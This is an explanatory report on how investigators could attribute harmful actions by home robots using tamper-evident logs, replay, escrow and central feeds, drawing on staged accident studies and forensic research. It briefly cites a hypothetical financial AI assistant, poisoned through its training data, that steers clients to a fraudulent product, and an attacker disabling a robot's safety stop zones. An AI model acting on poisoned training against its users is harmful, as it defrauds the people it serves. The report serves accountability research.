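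Voluntary standards fill part of the gap. IEEE standard 7001 sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for autonomous systems, covering different groups, including accident investigators. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, led the group that drafted the standard. A buyer or regulator could demand a particular level, but no maker has to meet one unless a contract or law requires it. China's planned compulsory standard for humanoids could go further, but it is still under consultation.

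Tamper evidence can help in court even where the law doesn't require it. Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically by comparing hashes, so no witness has to appear just to authenticate it. In the EU, courts presume that a timestamp from an approved provider is accurate and that the data has not changed since. If a notary had such a provider timestamp the robot's roots, anyone who claimed that the resident rewrote the log afterward would have to prove it.

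## Which harmful actions could investigators attribute from these records?

Even a log that a court accepts as genuine may not show who caused an accident. Attribution involves five questions, and records kept in the home answer some of them much better than others:

1. Which machine acted? A signed motor history can usually settle this alone. If a man trips in a hallway that a humanoid and a robot vacuum both use, the two records show which of them was there.
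2. On whose command? The log can settle which account, device or microphone the command came through, but not whose hand held the phone.
3. Under which software and model version? A log that stores a hash of each can settle this, especially if a security chip signs the hashes.
4. Through what cause? The log narrows the possibilities. Investigators usually also need the broken part, the model or a witness.
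5. Who is legally responsible? No log can settle this. The jury in the Florida Autopilot case had the car's data and still had to decide how to divide the blame.

The cause of a harmful action is often hard to find because an error can start several stages before it becomes visible. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco. Its perception software misclassified the situation, so its planning software made the car pull over instead of staying put. A log of only the final command would have implicated the planning software.

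### Staged accidents

The most direct evidence on robot recorders comes from RoboTIPS, a British research project that stages accidents with volunteers and asks investigators to explain them. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the planned first case, in which Rose falls and her robot fails to call for help. The people playing the neighbour and the paramedic would not know the plot. Investigators would have one day to work out what had happened from the recorder's data and written testimony.

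The pandemic delayed the staging, so Webb, Dumitru and colleagues first tried out the witness's part online (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021). They showed drawings of the scene to 22 people with no degree in robotics or medicine. Each played the neighbour and afterwards described what they had seen. The study tested the interview method without any recorder data, so it does not show what a recorder adds.

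In April 2022 the team ran a pilot in Bristol with Pepper, the touchscreen robot for which Winfield and colleagues had listed a recorder's contents. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene, read the recorder's data and interviewed the witnesses. Winfield described the testimony on his blog as "not always reliable", but the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role by combining it with the data. According to RoboTIPS (2025), two other investigators, an accident expert and a robot safety expert, did the same at the full event that July. In June 2023 a third exercise concerned a girl's distress over her robotic dog, whose behaviour had changed because of a software virus. The team staged only the investigation, partly for ethical reasons, and the investigators found the cause from testimony and recorder data.

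The fullest published account describes an exoskeleton accident that Winfield and colleagues staged in February 2024. A warehouse worker called Paul, who wears a frame with motors at the elbows, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on lifting boxes alone until the exoskeleton loses power and a box hits him in the face. The recorder took 12 readings every second, covering muscle signals and the position, force and temperature of each elbow.

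The two investigators explained Paul's accident with high confidence because every reading fell to zero as the power failed. They had low confidence about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from storing muscle readings. Even a complete record might not have settled whether he did, since someone can push with locked elbows, and a quick push can fall between two readings a second apart.

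The evidence of power loss was also less clear than Winfield and colleagues suggest when they call it unambiguous. A row of zeros could equally come from a broken recorder, a point raised in their debriefing. The organisers knew that somebody had disconnected the power, but a real investigator would not. The team therefore recommended a heartbeat, a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working.

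The investigators had trouble interpreting the muscle and control data without an exoskeleton expert, and said a tool for replaying the data would help. They also wished they had read the data before the interviews, so they could have asked better questions. But they saw a risk in reading the data first, because a log is persuasive even when it is incomplete.

These exercises suggest that investigators can make good use of a recorder, but they do not establish how often it would lead to the right answer. There were four exercises, based on three scenarios. The published accounts mention no comparison team that worked from testimony alone, so we cannot tell how much the recorder improved the result. Pepper followed a predefined routine, so investigators did not have to explain a learned model. The accounts also do not describe anyone trying to falsify the log, as a resident or maker might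 after a real injury.

### Traces from real machines

In *So fresh, so clean*, Onik, Alsmadi and colleagues (2024) built a tool that retrieves a Roomba's history from the company's cloud servers without touching the vacuum. For each cleaning run, the servers held a few fields that take up almost no space: the type of command, the software version, and whether the run was started from a remote app, from a local app or by hand.

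The researchers then staged a crime scene. They let the vacuum map a room, added a mock body and some knives, and ran it again. The second map showed two new "hazards", but the researchers had to look at the room to identify them. The area covered also fell by 19%, from 156 to 126 square feet, and the researchers attributed this drop to the body. That inference is weak, because the area also fell by 18% between two runs in a small bedroom with no body. Object recognition was also erratic. In four runs around the same studio flat, the vacuum detected 5, 5, 8 and 11 objects, including pet waste that is not on the researchers' list of the room's contents.

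The tool requires the user's login and cannot decrypt the vacuum's images. After a factory reset, it cannot retrieve runs recorded under an earlier account, but the vacuum keeps its total run count. If the count is 212 and the history lists only three runs, an investigator knows that 209 are missing.

Other work on robot forensics is at an earlier stage. *Forensic Investigation in Robots* examines how investigators could reconstruct events from recorded messages between a robot's components, and *A digital forensic framework* proposes a procedure for collecting evidence from across those components. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (2018) warns that evidence in working memory disappears when a robot loses power. In the Florida case, the risk came from switching the Tesla computer on, which could have overwritten a deleted file. If a robot poses no danger after a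 serious accident, the safest course is therefore to leave it as it is, on or off, until a specialist arrives.

### Why a complete record may not explain a model's choice

Suppose the robot with the kettle saved every image, touch reading and request its model received, and every command the model issued. Investigators could see that the model commanded the hand to open, but they might not be able to tell why. The model turns inputs into a command through billions of calculations with numbers it acquired in training, and no single number represents the edge of the table. Perhaps the visitor had just raised her hand, steam had fogged one camera, and the tablecloth had a dark stripe. Any of these might have led the model to let go, and the record would be consistent with all three explanations.

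Engineers can test the explanations by replaying the recorded inputs through the same model, but rounding can change the result even if they have the original settings and random seed. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units and may combine their results in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but they can change the model's choice when it is almost evenly balanced between holding on and letting go.

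The kind of replay determines how quickly the differences grow. If the engineers give the model the recorded image at every step, a small deviation in one movement does not affect the next image. In a simulated kitchen, each movement changes what the robot sees next, so a one-millimetre deviation can grow until the simulated robot does something quite different. Replaying the recorded images is the better test of what the model did, while a simulation can help investigators explore what might have happened next.

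Because of this variation, the engineers should replay the accident many times and report how often the hand opens. Suppose it opens in 430 of 1,000 replays with the recorded inputs, but in only 2 of 1,000 after they correct a drifting touch sensor. That would be strong evidence that the drift contributed. If the figures were 3 and 0, the difference could easily be due to chance. Such a low rate might also mean that the replay had left something out, such as a setting or the exact model version.

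Changing one input at a time can mislead investigators when an accident may have more than one cause. If the hand stays closed when engineers correct the touch sensor's drift, and also when they replace the striped tablecloth with a plain one, then the accident required both the drift and the stripes. But if either was enough to cause it, correcting only one changes nothing, and a careless investigator would rule out both. The engineers therefore also need a run in which they correct both at once.

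The edited images must also be realistic. A grey rectangle over the tablecloth removes the stripe, but the model may react to the rectangle. Restaging the scene with a real cloth and cold water in the kettle would avoid this, but it would change the light and the exact position of the arm. Even a successful test shows only which input mattered. Finding out why the model learned to react that way requires examining its training, and judging whether it is defective requires measuring how often it makes the same mistake in other kitchens.

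### What investigators can do without the maker's help

How far investigators can take this depends on their access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels:

- With full access to the model and its training data, investigators can compare it with a known good version and look for the training examples behind a mistake. For large models, these methods are often approximate, so the results are clues and do not prove a cause.
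- With partial access, they have the logs, settings and requests but cannot look inside the model. They can line up the records and replay the parts of the system they can reach.
- With no access beyond the system's behaviour, they can test how it responds or build a substitute model that imitates it. But what they learn from the substitute may not be true of the original.

The paper illustrates this with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the model traces the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence. The firm using the assistant determines how it happened with medium confidence. An outside regulator can show only that the behaviour was harmful, and with low confidence, because the supplier has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their procedure on a collection of real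 cases.

A household with a good local log would have partial access. If the model runs on the robot, as 1X says NEO's does, the household would also still have a working copy after the accident, unlike a customer of an online AI service. An investigator could run the recorded inputs through that copy without seeing inside it, if the maker provided a port for this. A software update could replace the copy overnight, so the button that locks the log should also postpone updates.

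The maker could also deposit each model version with an independent body. At 10 GB a version, weekly updates would take up 520 GB a year, and one copy of each version would serve every robot of that type. The maker would need assurance that competitors could not obtain the copies, which escrow could provide.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify a missing tool they call model version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between a behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. A home robot could provide most of this by logging its security chip's signed record of the software alongside its actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also remind investigators that a system may have caused harm while working as built, without being attacked. In the kettle case, that would mean an ordinary misjudgement by the model. An investigator who overlooked this possibility might keep looking for an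 intruder or blame the resident.

### When the command is in doubt

A remote operator's slip is one of the easier harmful actions to attribute. The home log would show an open session, an "open hand" command from that session at 3:50:12, and the model's proposal to keep holding. This identifies the session that caused the release, though not necessarily the reason for it. Suppose the arm was moving at half a metre a second and the operator's picture was 0.4 seconds old. The hand would then have been 20 centimetres from where she saw it, and she might have let go at what looked like the right moment. If every video frame had a number, and the operator's computer attached the number of the frame on screen to each command, investigators could calculate the delay from the home log. But the maker writes the software on both ends, so an independent expert would have to check that the frame numbers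 were genuine.

Investigators with only a text log could blame the wrong person if the robot misheard a spoken command. If the resident said "don't put it down" and the robot recorded "put it down", he would appear to have ordered the action that caused the accident. The Next Web (2022) describes a similar doubt about a robot that fails to respond to a call for help, either because a loud fan drowned out the call or because the robot misunderstood it. Investigators need the original audio to tell these explanations apart. They could ask several people who don't know about the dispute to write down what they hear, then run the recording through the same version of the speech recogniser. A robot could also store the recogniser's second-best guess, which takes up only a few bytes and might have included the missing "don't".

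An intruder with stolen credentials leaves a valid but misleading record. The log would show that the resident's account unlocked the front door at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar device, but not who was using the account. To find out, investigators would have to trace the connection through the maker's login service and an internet provider. If each phone signed its commands with a key that could not leave the phone, an intruder could not unlock the door with only a stolen password, though a partner who borrowed the phone still could.

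An intruder can also change the robot's safety settings and leave before anyone gets hurt. *CAI* (2025) describes a software tool that examined a wheeled industrial robot and found evidence that an attacker had disabled its protective stop zones. Such evidence can show that somebody interfered with the robot without identifying them.

### When a part fails, or nobody complains

Local logs are best suited to investigating failed joints. If the difference between a finger's commanded and actual positions suggests a snapped cable, an engineer can open the finger to check. The physical part is independent evidence that nobody can alter by editing a file, and the previous month's motor history might show the cable stretching. The log also lists the part number and any repair, which may shift the dispute from the maker to the person who fitted the finger.

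Suppose an owner orders his robot to shove his lodger, then smashes the robot with a hammer five minutes later. The local log would be lost, and the root hashes held by an outside notary could not restore it. But if the shove triggered an upload to escrow, the robot would have had time to send the command, the motor history and the video.

The owner could prevent investigators from attributing a harmful action by unplugging the router beforehand, which would also cut off a central feed. A maker could prevent this by making the robot refuse to work offline, but then a broken connection would leave a frail resident without help to get out of bed.

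Harm that nobody reports is even harder to attribute. A man with dementia may not remember that the robot grips his arm too tightly every morning, or may be unable to tell anyone. The grip would not trigger a saved clip, and the motor history would expire after 30 days. Commitments can prove that a record is genuine, and escrow holders can open it on request, but neither helps if nobody asks for the record before it expires.

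Software could search for patterns of repeated harm, either in a central feed or on the robot itself. Suppose that in 20 of 10,000 homes a robot is repeatedly hurting somebody. A detector that finds 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other homes each month would flag 18 homes correctly and about 100 wrongly, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. If the detector ran on the robot, it could send an independent body a one-line alert without video, and a nurse could visit. About 100 innocent households a month would still have to explain themselves. The alert also must not go only to the robot's owner, who may be using the robot to hurt the victim.

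### Comparing the arrangements

The entries below are inferred from how each design works, not from test results. They assume that the robot recorded the event and that its sensors were correct. Shen and colleagues showed that even authenticated readings can misrepresent what a robot did.

| Case | Plain local log | With outside commitments | With secure hardware and escrow as well | Central feed to the maker |
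|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's slip | Identifies the session, unless the maker edits the log | Identifies the session and exposes later edits | Also shows which software was running | Identifies the session, but the maker holds the evidence |
| Misread spoken command | Shows the error if the robot saved the sound | Same, and exposes later edits | A saved clip also survives the loss of the robot | Shows the error if the feed includes sound |
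| Stolen credentials | Identifies the account and device, unless the intruder edits the log | Identifies the account and device, and exposes later edits | Same, with a copy out of the intruder's reach if a trigger fired | Also shows other homes the intruder entered |
| Failed joint | Usually identifies the part | Same, and exposes later edits | Same, with a copy outside the home | Also shows the same failure in other homes |
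| Owner orders harm and destroys the robot | Nothing survives | Shows only that a log existed | Command and motor history, if the robot was online and a trigger fired | Everything up to the loss of connection |
| Repeated harm nobody reports | Evidence expires unread | Evidence expires unread | Evidence expires unread, unless the robot alerts an outsider | Can reveal the harm if somebody looks for it |

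Commitments help most when somebody might edit the log after an accident, and escrow helps most when the robot is destroyed. Neither helps much in diagnosing a snapped cable, and no arrangement identifies who used a stolen login.

### What a central feed would add

A central feed has advantages. If a resident collapses and the robot fails to react, someone watching the feed could call an ambulance, while a later investigation would come too late to help. The data also survive if the robot is burned or smashed. And a feed can reveal patterns across many homes that no single household could see, as crash reports do for cars.

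The last advantage is greatest for errors by the model. A snapped cable produces an abnormal motor reading that a robot can report in a few bytes, but misjudging the edge of a table produces no fault code. An engineer comparing video from 500 kitchens might notice that the error happens mainly with glass tables. Makers could collect some examples from households that agreed to share clips of near misses, but they would get fewer, and those households might not be typical.

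Other benefits require much less data than a continuous video stream. Rose's robot could not connect to the internet, so a video feed would have failed when she needed it. If the robot had been set up to send a heartbeat signal every minute, a server could have alerted a neighbour when the signals stopped, without receiving any images. Login records kept by the maker could also expose an intruder who entered 300 homes in one night.

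A feed also requires a lot of bandwidth. Four cameras sending 5 megabits a second each would fill a 20-megabit upload connection. At 36 GB per robot per day, 10,000 robots would send 360 TB a day, or nearly 11 petabytes a month. A maker would be tempted to reduce the quality or drop the motor data, and the feed might then lack the details needed to distinguish an operator's command from the model's.

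A central feed could store everything without anyone examining it. It also would not protect evidence from the company that runs it, which may be a party to the dispute, as Tesla was when it failed to find the data from the Florida crash. A maker's feed would therefore need outside commitments just as much as a local log does.

The privacy risk also extends beyond the cameras. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that used a vacuum's laser distance sensor as a microphone. The attackers could recover spoken digits from traces of nearby objects' vibrations in the reflected light. A feed that left out sound but included the raw laser readings could therefore still expose conversations. Encryption also leaves some information visible to outsiders. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum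 Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) identified a vacuum's activities from patterns in its network traffic and tested the method in a second home.

### An unsolved combination

In a survey of 96 papers, Gong and colleagues list "privacy-preserving accountability" among seven open problems. Investigators need evidence of what a robot perceived, planned, decided and did, but recording all of it would invade people's privacy. Gong and colleagues suggest combining cryptographic commitments, attestation by secure hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs. They say that each covers only part of the problem, and that nobody has yet settled how to combine them into a complete system for robots.

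Existing prototypes support this assessment. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines outside commitments with a separate key for each event, but it records the actions of software agents, which have no motors or cameras. Socarrat gives a robot write-once storage, but a person who opens the box can alter the contents. The RoboTIPS recorders have been used in mock investigations, but their draft standard has no protection against forgery.

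Combining the parts creates problems that none of them has alone. For example, the robot might count 30 days of use before deleting a clip, while the escrow holders destroy its key on a calendar date. That could leave a clip nobody can open. A visitor's request to preserve the evidence has to reach the robot, the storage company and at least two escrow holders in time. If it reaches only the robot, the clip may be preserved but she may be unable to open it because the key is gone.
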